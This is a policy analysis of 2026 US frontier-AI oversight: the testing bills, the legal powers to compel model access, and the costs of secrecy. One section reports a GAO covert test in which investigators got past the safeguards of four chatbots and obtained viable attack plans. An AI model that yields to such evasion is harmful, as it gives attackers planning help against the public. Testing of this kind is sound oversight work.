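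The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had warned of this problem in June. Responding to OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, it argued that third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The objection applies to all three bills, but it is a stronger reason to develop the methods soon than to wait, because auditors will learn which methods work partly by trying them.

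### What a private auditor can check

A private auditor can check whether a developer ran its promised tests, whether its filters were on, and whether managers overruled a safety team that wanted to delay a release. NNSA has no special knowledge of these matters, but without its records an auditor can't tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon reveals a real secret or is a plausible-sounding error.

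The FRONTIER Act illustrates this difference, probably unintentionally. The verifier's lead official must certify that each report does not "omit any material information", but the July text requires no security clearances and its rules for verifiers do not provide for classified tests. A verifier without clearances can't know what classified information its report omits. It could disclose this gap, since the bill requires it to describe any limits on its work. It could also subcontract part of the assessment to specialists, perhaps at a national laboratory, but the laboratory could not share Restricted Data with it.

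The agencies lose most of their advantage when testing for dangerous behaviour. A verifier with full access to a developer's staff, records and systems might learn more than an agency that receives only a finished model. The agencies keep some of their advantage when testing for hacking. Private experts are very good at hacking, but only intelligence agencies know which unpublished techniques foreign states already use.

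The usual worry about private auditors is that the companies they audit pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later failed. Under FRONTIER, developers would likewise choose their verifiers. The bill tries to reduce this risk with conflict-of-interest rules, disclosure of funding and the threat that verifiers could lose their licence. Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, but they have other conflicts. The NSA, for example, wants to use the models it tests.

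It makes sense for cleared government staff to test for secret knowledge of nuclear and other weapons, and for private verifiers to examine company practices and most kinds of dangerous behaviour. None of the three bills appears to split the work this way. SAFE comes closest because its evaluators would work for the government, so NNSA could more easily share secrets with those who had clearances.

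### The argument over the bills

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. He argues that nobody can write perfect rules for a technology that changes this fast. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

The July text provides little of that accountability, because it gives verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier that had approved the model. The immunity has a practical justification, since no small organisation could insure itself against losses of that size. But it leaves loss of licence as the main penalty, and catastrophes are too rare to expose bad verifiers quickly. If a verifier's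 approved models together carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it would have a 95% chance of going five years without one (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). Surprise government retests would expose poor work sooner, and the bill lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time.

In September, safety, consumer and other groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders with three main demands: binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the demands on audits and states but not the one on standards. The SAFE draft appears to meet all three.

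The main objection to earlier versions had been that they would override state laws. The sponsors of the July bill wanted a single national standard to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft on which FRONTIER was based was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its override of state laws made it harmful on balance. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, listed the laws that the July bill would displace in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois law requires yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), so a slow federal scheme could have replaced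 audits that were about to begin. Trahan's November revision answers this objection, but gives up the single national standard that the July sponsors had used to promote the bill to industry.

The same post found that the July bill had dropped the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers. An employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence and still lose their job for it. This is a serious gap in a system that relies on developers to report their own failures, and it would be easy to fix.

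AI companies have their own proposals. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The comparison with FRONTIER is more informative than the one with current law. The June ban showed that officials can now act with few published criteria, so almost any statute with ordinary legal protections would make stopping a model harder.

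Groups concerned with civil liberties are divided. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the June draft's implications for free expression deserved closer study. That concern applies more strongly to MONITOR, because American courts are very suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication, and a developer could argue that posting a model's weights is publishing. An order against one model, based on written findings about a specific danger, would be easier to defend. Common Cause and Demand Progress Action, which campaign for democratic rights, signed the September letter in favour of binding standards.

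### What can still move in January

Like S. 2938, FRONTIER and MONITOR will lapse with the current Congress on 3 January 2027. That deadline matters little for the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft on which its sponsors are collecting comments. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had pushed for a committee to take up FRONTIER in September and add rules on containing models during tests. The committee does not appear to have voted on the bill.

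Democrats lead all three proposals and will control the new Congress, which improves the proposals' chances. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the President can veto whatever passes. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. But it would also override state AI laws. Republicans may want that override in exchange for their votes, and the safety groups have already rejected it.

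An emergency power to stop a model probably has the best chance of passing. It appears in FRONTIER, in SAFE and in the House bill of July. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". Congress could pass that power without settling who should test models, but the officials using it would rely on whatever evidence developers chose to provide.

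States may act before the federal government does. In November, California released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and none of the three leading federal proposals would stop the state from adopting them.

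## What law would let the government compel testing

No federal statute requires a developer to let the government test an AI model, which is why members of Congress have written bills to require it. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing law to get two Claude models taken off the market, so the government already has some power over developers. The debate often runs together four different powers:

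- demanding information, such as the results of a developer's own tests
- using the model, through access to it or with a copy of its weights
- blocking a release until someone has tested the model
- withdrawing a model that customers already use.

An agency can have one of these without the others. For example, President Biden's 2023 order covered only the first, and the June export ban amounted only to the last.

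*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveyed older statutes and concluded that they could supply parts of a system for tracking and licensing frontier models, but that a complete system would need new legislation. The table shows the closest existing law for each power.

| Power | Closest existing law | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding information | Defense Production Act surveys | Doubts about permanent reporting on safety |
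| Using the model | Defense Production Act orders | Companies can usually refuse to supply what they do not sell |
| Blocking a release | Export controls and emergency economic powers | Both concern foreign users |
| Withdrawing a model | Export controls, and the Atomic Energy Act for nuclear secrets | No general power over American users |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War. Section 705 of the act, listed in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President demand information, reports and sworn testimony, and inspect a company's records, "premises or property". The Commerce Department mostly uses it to survey industries that matter to defence, and surveyed the American AI industry as early as 1994. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000,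 a year in jail or both, according to PolicyRisk. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but the jail term may deter the executive responsible for refusing.

Biden's order appears to have relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Critics said the act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments weak, because safety testing is part of making any sophisticated product and section 705 does not require an emergency. They were more troubled that the order demanded reports on an "ongoing basis", whereas earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment. No court ruled on the issue, because nobody sued before President Trump revoked the order.

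The best argument that officials can already require a test rests on the words "premises or property". A model's weights are property, and because they are billions of numbers, the only practical way to inspect them is to run the model. But *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that forcing a company to disclose a model does not fit neatly into any part of the act, and describes the information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains. Inspecting property also usually means examining it where it is, so a court might let inspectors run tests on the developer's own computers but would be much less likely to let them take a copy of the weights.

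Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President give government orders priority, require companies to accept them, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to get Claude on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government's authority depends on whether it wants an existing product or a new one. Priority access to a product already on sale is routine. The act does not clearly let the government order a product that the company does not make, and the Commerce Department's own regulations let companies reject such orders unless the department directs otherwise.

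CAISI's testers could probably use Title I of the Defense Production Act to get ordinary customer access to a released model. They would have a weaker claim to an unreleased model, a version with its safeguards removed, or a copy of the weights, because most leading developers don't sell these. In theory, the President could also allocate scarce chips only to developers that accept testing. Bullock and colleagues called that kind of use more aggressive than any before it, and presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

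The original act also let the President requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. An official who claimed that the rest of the act allows the government to take a model's weights would have to explain why Congress let the explicit power expire.

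Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. It seems to have still been in use eight days later, when the administration announced up to $150 million in new funding under it (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). A lapse would affect surveys less than orders because section 705, by its own terms, stays in force for two years after the rest of the act, though little of the act would then be left to administer. The U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President* contains a nearly identical power, tied to several chapters of military law on the defence industry.

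### Export controls and emergency powers

Commerce relied on two legal grounds when it sent Anthropic the is-informed letter in June, according to Mayer Brown. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The firm thought the letter's use of both grounds was new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over such access, which suggests its sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power. The letter also covered every foreign person, although the regulation is about particular countries. Commerce soon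 withdrew the letter, and no court appears to have ruled on these points.

Even if the letter was lawful, Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could obey such a letter and keep serving Americans. Officials may therefore find this power less useful once companies run such checks.

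Export rules also generally exempt software that its owner has published without restrictions, so a letter that can stop foreigners from using a closed model would do little once a model's weights are public. The exemption helps the rules avoid free-speech challenges like those that defeated export limits on encryption software in the 1990s.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or its nationals, once he has declared an emergency that comes largely from abroad. He can also demand sworn reports before, during or after a transaction, according to the text of the act published by the Brennan Center (2020). Bullock and colleagues suggested that he could make American developers pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. This is the closest existing law comes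 to requiring tests before release, but it would not cover sales to Americans.

It might not survive in court either. Congress exempted "information" and "informational materials" from the act, and whether model weights count as either is unsettled. The Supreme Court also recently rejected a broad reading of the President's emergency economic powers when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

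### Contracts and consumer protection

A government contract can supply all four powers, because the developer agrees to them. Officials could refuse to buy from any company that releases a large model without an outside audit. They could also bar their contractors from dealing with such a company, a step that Bullock and colleagues called novel but likely to hold up in court. A developer can still turn the contract down, and even a large one may do so. Anthropic refused to change its rules for the Pentagon at the risk of losing all its federal business.

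The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can demand confidential business information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices. Its past settlements have required companies to accept outside audits, and several required them to delete models built from illegally collected data. Those cases were about privacy and data security, and a court might not agree that releasing an untested model is unfair to consumers. But a developer that advertised government testing and then avoided it could face a fairly ordinary deception case.

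### When a model works out a nuclear secret

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data does not depend on where the information came from. If a model trained only on published physics and engineering papers combines them to produce a correct detail of weapon design that the government still keeps secret, that answer is Restricted Data under the government's traditional reading of the act.

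The developer might then have a nuclear secret in its ordinary chat logs. It would probably not have committed a crime, because the offence of disclosing Restricted Data requires intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe that the data will be used that way. A company that did not know what its model could do would have a good defence. A warning from NNSA would weaken that defence, so a developer that volunteers for nuclear tests takes on some legal risk that a less careful competitor avoids.

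The Attorney General can also ask a court to forbid "acts or practices" that the Energy Department believes will break the law. A judge could order the developer to block certain answers or, in an extreme case, to switch the model off. Unlike an export letter, such an order would also keep the secret from Americans.

It is unclear whether the weights themselves could be Restricted Data. They might contain the information in unreadable form, as a compressed file contains a document. But the model may instead work out the information each time, as a good physicist could, and nobody treats a physicist's brain as classified. If the weights were Restricted Data, the developer could not let most of its own staff handle them, so a court would probably look hard for a narrower reading of the term.

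Bullock and colleagues described how the Energy Department might build a licensing system on this act. The department would declare by regulation that models that fail certain safety criteria are likely to produce Restricted Data, and then require a permit for them under its existing rules on access to such data. They thought this somewhat unlikely without new legislation, partly because it would be hard to show in advance that a developer had reason to expect harm.

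Before going to court, the department would also need evidence that a model produces secrets, which it would get by testing the model. It can test a released model as any customer would, provided its questions contain no classified information, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased one.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

Only one court has directly considered whether private people can create a nuclear secret from public information. In the late 1970s, Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, pieced together a hydrogen bomb design from published material and interviews. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It".

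The Energy Department saw a draft and objected that it contained Restricted Data. The magazine refused to cut the passages, so in March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop publication. The magazine argued that Morland had used no secret documents. The government replied that combining scattered public facts can create a secret that none of them reveals alone.

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. The judge, Robert Warren, reasoned that a history of past decisions was different from technical information about a bomb, and that free speech could not protect information destructive enough to threaten life. He barred publication while the case before him continued.

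The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a local newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter with much the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article that autumn.

The government could easily apply its 1979 argument to an AI model, which does what Morland did but much faster. But the precedent is weak. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that the ruling does not bind other courts and that the Supreme Court has never considered the question. The order also failed because it restrained one publisher while others could find the same information. An order against one closed model would have the same weakness once a second model could give the same answer.

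### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency can decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an EPA plan to shift American power generation away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the court also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the major questions doctrine would apply to a federal approval system for AI, an industry that attracted more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024.

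The government can reply that Congress deliberately writes national security statutes in broad terms. Rozenshtein makes a version of this point about the Defense Production Act, which plainly authorises some compulsion. But he reads the tariff ruling as applying the doctrine, even though the tariffs also rested on a broad national security statute. The reply becomes weaker the further an order departs from the statute's traditional use. Courts would probably uphold a one-off survey of AI developers but not a duty to submit every new model for testing.

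Congress can remove this objection by passing a clear law. The objections under the Bill of Rights also apply to laws that Congress passes.

### Free speech

A prior restraint is a government order that stops someone from publishing, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Under the Pentagon Papers case, the government can stop a newspaper from printing a secret only by showing that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

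Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that kept him from publishing an encryption program, and the courts sided with him. The appeals court protected the source code, which programmers read and discuss, but not the machine-readable version, which only a computer can use. Mark and Scher argue that model weights resemble the machine-readable version. They think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, and the text that people create with models. A developer could answer that a language model's function is to produce language, so the machine can't be clearly separated from the speech.

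Even if models are protected, a licensing system can be lawful. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts have required:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- a chance to go to court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A promptness requirement would be a problem for S. 2938, which bars release until the developer has complied but sets no deadline for finishing the tests. The NSA's classified threshold for hacking ability is lawful as part of a voluntary scheme, but the government would struggle to defend it as a clear standard if it used the threshold to block a release.

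How a testing rule fares in court also depends on what it tests for. A rule against models that give instructions for biological weapons depends on what the model writes, and courts examine such rules most strictly, though they might still uphold it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to listed terrorist groups, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher expect that reasoning to help defend rules on biological weapons, but warn that some courts may find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

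A duty to give testers access is much easier to defend than a ban on release, because it does not stop anyone from publishing. An order to build a special version without safeguards is harder to defend. In the Pentagon dispute, Rozenshtein noted that forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude could amount to making the company express values it rejects. That objection is weaker when only testers will see the modified model.

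### Searches and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. The standard for demanding documents is low. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency has mainly had to show that it has authority, that its demand is reasonably specific, and that the information is relevant. It generally needs a warrant to enter a building or search a computer without consent.

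Courts allow warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. AI development is not on the list and has no comparable history of regulation. The court also struck down a law that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotel owners could not ask a neutral official to review the demand first. A testing statute could meet that requirement by giving developers a few days to ask a judge to review a testing order before they had to comply.

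The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that this includes trade secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research data before it could sell pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that using or revealing data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because the law guaranteed confidentiality during those years. Monsanto had submitted its other data without that guarantee in return for permission to sell, so using or revealing it was not a taking.

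The court also refused to stop the programme in advance, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. A developer therefore probably could not use this argument to keep its weights from testers. But it might be able to claim billions of dollars if officials promised to use the weights only for testing and then lent them to a government laboratory for research. Under *Monsanto*, a bill that guarantees confidentiality gives developers a stronger claim than one, like S. 2938, that has no provision on how officials may use the weights.

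A developer could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a later case that the government lost. Officials had required raisin growers to give up part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest. The court held that this was a taking and distinguished *Monsanto*, saying, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A frontier model that can break into computer networks looks more like the pesticide. But a developer that gives up its weights hands over the product itself, whereas Monsanto handed over data about its product's safety. The government could more easily defend requiring access to the model on the developer's own computers.

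### A developer that refuses

Suppose an American developer plans to launch a powerful closed model in six weeks. CAISI asks for the weights so that testers with security clearances can run the model on a classified computer. The developer refuses. It has no government contracts, and no agency has evidence that the model is dangerous.

Commerce could send a section 705 demand that week for the developer's training records, security plans and test results. It would probably get most of them, though the developer could ask a court to narrow the request. If Commerce also demanded the weights, the developer would argue that the power to survey industry does not include taking its main product. The dispute could easily outlast the six weeks. Commerce could also place a priority order under Title I, but the developer could reply that it does not supply weights to anyone. If Commerce rejected that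 reply, the developer could obey under protest and ask a court for an emergency order, which can be granted within days.

An export letter would put far more pressure on the developer. It could bar foreign nationals, including the developer's own engineers, from accessing the model, which might delay the launch. But the legal ground for such a letter is a risk that the model will reach foreign military intelligence, so officials would have to assert that the model was dangerous to get a test of whether it was. They could also offer to withdraw the letter in return for the weights, but they would then be using export law to get something it does not authorise.

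If the launch went ahead, testers could buy access like any other customer and examine the public version. Cybersecurity officials could warn hospitals and power companies to prepare. The developer would also have taken a legal risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects voluntary schemes with broad participation to become standards of care. If the model later caused harm, injured people could tell a court that every other leading developer had accepted testing.

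A well-written statute would let the agency order the developer to provide access by a set date, and the developer would have a few days to object before a judge. The developer could not launch the model until the tests ended or a deadline passed, perhaps 30 days later. The agency would test the model on the developer's premises unless it showed that it needed to use classified questions, and it would have to delete any copy of the weights afterwards. If it found a grave danger, it would need separate authority to keep the model off the market and would have to justify that decision in court.

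The developer might still argue that the statute did not cover it. If coverage depended on the amount of computing used in training, lawyers could dispute whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering companies by their yearly spending on AI research or computing. A court could determine from a company's accounts whether it was covered much faster than it could resolve a dispute about how engineers trained one model.

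The agency would also need time to issue its rules. Under the ordinary process that Mark and Scher describe, the White House may review a draft for up to 90 days, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may review the final version for another 90. These steps can take up to eight months, on top of the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. Congress could shorten or waive them, and probably should, because the technology changes so quickly.

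Congress would have to pass a law before an agency could reliably insist on running its own tests or delay a launch until they were finished. Legislation is less necessary for gathering information, because the government can already use its survey power to obtain most of what developers write down, though a clear law would give regular reporting a firmer legal basis. The government would also need a statute to make a developer withdraw a model from American users, except perhaps where the model reveals nuclear secrets. Because officials have shown that they can get much the same result with an export letter, that statute would have to limit their discretion as well as add to their powers.

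## What secrecy protects and what it costs

A law could require developers to submit their models for testing without specifying who may see the results. Agencies that test models have to protect four kinds of information, some of it far more sensitive than the rest: weapons knowledge, weaknesses an attacker could use, the test questions, and the developer's secrets.

### What there is to protect

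The questions in a weapons test can be as sensitive as the answers. Anyone who reads a question about why a certain design fails learns that it does fail, and the marking guide has to contain the correct explanation. If the subject is nuclear, that explanation may be Restricted Data, which officials must protect by law.

A record of what a model can do for an attacker is also dangerous. In June 2026 a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly secure government computer systems within hours during tests with intelligence agencies (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). A list of those weaknesses would help foreign spies until someone repaired them. Even Hickok (2026), a strong critic of the NSA's scheme, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive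 Order* that classifying its benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

Test questions can leak into a model's training data, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned in 2024. If a model can solve a share *p* of the questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, it will score

c + (1 − c) × p

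A model that can solve 40% of a test's questions without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to 30%, will score 58%. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer that had those 30% in advance could instead train its model to refuse or fail them, which would lower the score to 28% although the model was as dangerous as before.

Developers also give testers material they would not show a competitor. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, models with no guardrails, and internal policy guidance.

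Only weapons knowledge and exploitable weaknesses clearly need classification. Testers can keep test questions private without it, as CAISI does with PortBench, and contracts and trade-secret law can protect a company's material. Some secrets also need protection for longer than others. A warhead design can stay dangerous for decades, but a software flaw is dangerous only until most users have installed the fix, and a test question needs protection only until testers retire it. The NSA could therefore publish much of its work on hacking after a delay, though it has not announced any plan to do so.

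### Who bears the cost

Outsiders cannot check the method behind a secret result. NNSA's tests of Claude are an extreme case because the agency has released no results. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said of the White House framework that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

Secrecy also makes it hard to correct a misleading claim. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. The official whom Finley quoted said only that the model had identified weaknesses in that time, not that it could exploit them. The difference matters to anyone deciding how strictly to regulate such models, but the NSA declined to comment.

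Developers without clearances cannot fix problems that testers are not allowed to describe to them. NNSA gave Anthropic only high-level scores until the two sides agreed on a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff could read. Hickok expects the NSA's benchmark to cause similar trouble for developers' staff and for the security professionals who protect American infrastructure. Organisations with many cleared staff have this problem too. GAO found that the Defense Department had difficulty sharing lessons about weaknesses in its own weapon systems, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

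Smaller companies cannot learn where the NSA's threshold lies. The June order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models for defence where appropriate (Federal Register, 2026), but the criteria for early access are secret, so a hospital cannot tell whether it qualifies. Companies that build products on other firms' models also have a stake in the rules, because a government review could delay a model they need. One of them, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, had gone to court over the June export ban, and in September its founder supported Protect Democracy's lawsuit to obtain the framework (Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*).

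The public cannot contest a decision it does not know about, and courts cannot review it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026) reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. It did not name the models or explain how officials can reject a model under a voluntary scheme. If a developer quietly accepts such a decision, there is no public record of it, and customers or competitors who might have objected cannot do so.

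Freedom of Information requests have not helped much. Protect Democracy asked for records, including those showing the legal authority for the framework. According to Bot Mutiny, the records the government withheld in October include a draft of the executive order with officials' discussion of their legal authority. Explaining which law officials are relying on seems unlikely to help a hacker, but the government may have withheld the draft as confidential legal advice rather than for security reasons. Judges can read withheld records in private, but they usually defer to agencies on what would harm national security.

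### When the tester also gathers intelligence

The NSA's conflict between repairing a flaw and using it for spying is clearest in encryption, because the agency both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Private discussions had been going on since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

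The public learned of this only in December. The NSA issued a warning to move to newer encryption, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the discoveries did not affect the newer standards and posed no immediate threat.

Keeping quiet for months avoided telling rivals where to look. But anyone can record encrypted messages now and read them once there is a way to decrypt them. A hospital that would have changed its encryption in August if warned has sent several more months of messages that an attacker might one day read. An agency that intercepts foreign messages gains from the same delay.

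There is no public evidence that the NSA used the findings or held back the warning for that reason. VandeHei reported that the agency issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which is some evidence against a deliberate delay. He considered the government's handling smart and proactive.

The NSA has kept a software flaw secret for its own use before, with bad results. It reportedly used a weakness in Microsoft Windows for about five years before telling the company. In April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the weakness. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool and disrupted hospitals across England.

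The government decides whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the 2017 charter for this process, the NSA serves as secretariat, and agreements with private partners may restrict what agencies can disclose. Such an agreement could cover a flaw that officials find using a developer's unreleased model. The AI-cybersecurity clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, could report flaws to the people who repair them, but the terms on which companies join are not public, and Protect Democracy (2026) is also suing for records about the clearinghouse.

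Keeping a flaw secret is worth less when others are likely to find it. If rivals have a 10% chance of finding it each month, there is only a 28% chance that they still won't have it after a year (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Better AI models probably raise the monthly chance, and the two companies' independent discoveries in encryption fit that pattern. The case for telling the manufacturer promptly therefore gets stronger as models improve. The government could encourage this by sending every flaw found during a model's test to CISA at the same time as the NSA. CISA has no use for the flaws in spying, so it could argue for repairing them.

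### GAO's published test of four chatbots

GAO was more open. In spring 2026 it covertly tested four public chatbots, and on 18 November it published the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked for the study.

The investigators tested the four most-used chatbots: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. After consulting experts, they chose two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. This was a safeguard evaluation because they tested the versions any customer can use.

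In less than 12 hours, each of the four chatbots produced a plan that GAO judged viable. The safeguards reacted in every case, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They checked the parts of the plans that they safely could, through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The plans had some errors, including roads in the wrong place (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

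ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that the investigators ran the experiment only once with each chatbot. If chatbots produced a plan in half of such attempts, all four would still produce one about 6% of the time, so the test cannot give a reliable success rate. It is still good evidence that the safeguards at all four companies could fail, and an attacker can try more than once.

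The evidence of uplift is weaker. According to GAO's summary, the information was not new, but the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The summary does not mention a comparison group that attempted the same task with a search engine, which would have tested the claimed time saving directly.

The companies replied in letters that GAO printed with the report. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google said the investigators had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

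GAO also redacted the details of the plans and did not disclose which chatbot produced each one, so customers cannot use the report to choose a safer product. The results would not have supported a ranking anyway, because GAO made only one attempt per chatbot and used two different tasks. GAO shared findings with companies that asked, but Anthropic's reply suggests that the company did not receive enough information to reproduce the test.

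Publication drew a public response from each company, and Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress, promised that one of her first hearings would be on AI risks. The companies also told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, but they do that regularly, so GAO's test may not be the reason. A confidential report could have reached them sooner than November, though it would have put less pressure on them to act. Publishing the result probably helped attackers little, since the techniques for getting past the safeguards were already common.

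### What partial disclosure can fix

GAO's report shows that an agency can publish its main finding and method while withholding the dangerous details. Several other arrangements fall between full secrecy and full publication.

| Arrangement | Cost it reduces | Cost it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted but unclassified lists | Developers can build safeguards without knowing the secrets behind them | Outsiders cannot check the lists |
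| Public method with secret questions | Outsiders can examine the method, and small companies can learn the threshold | Outsiders cannot spot a bad question |
| Summary results by level of risk | The public learns that a danger exists | Developers do not learn what to fix |
| Cleared staff at companies | Someone at the developer can learn about the fault | Small companies may have no cleared staff |
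| Reports to congressional committees | Elected officials can question decisions | The public may never hear the answers |
| Inspectors general | An official with access can look for misuse and inconsistent decisions | A developer still has nowhere to appeal |
| Sharing with allies | A second team of experts can check the results | Allied agencies may also want to use the weaknesses |

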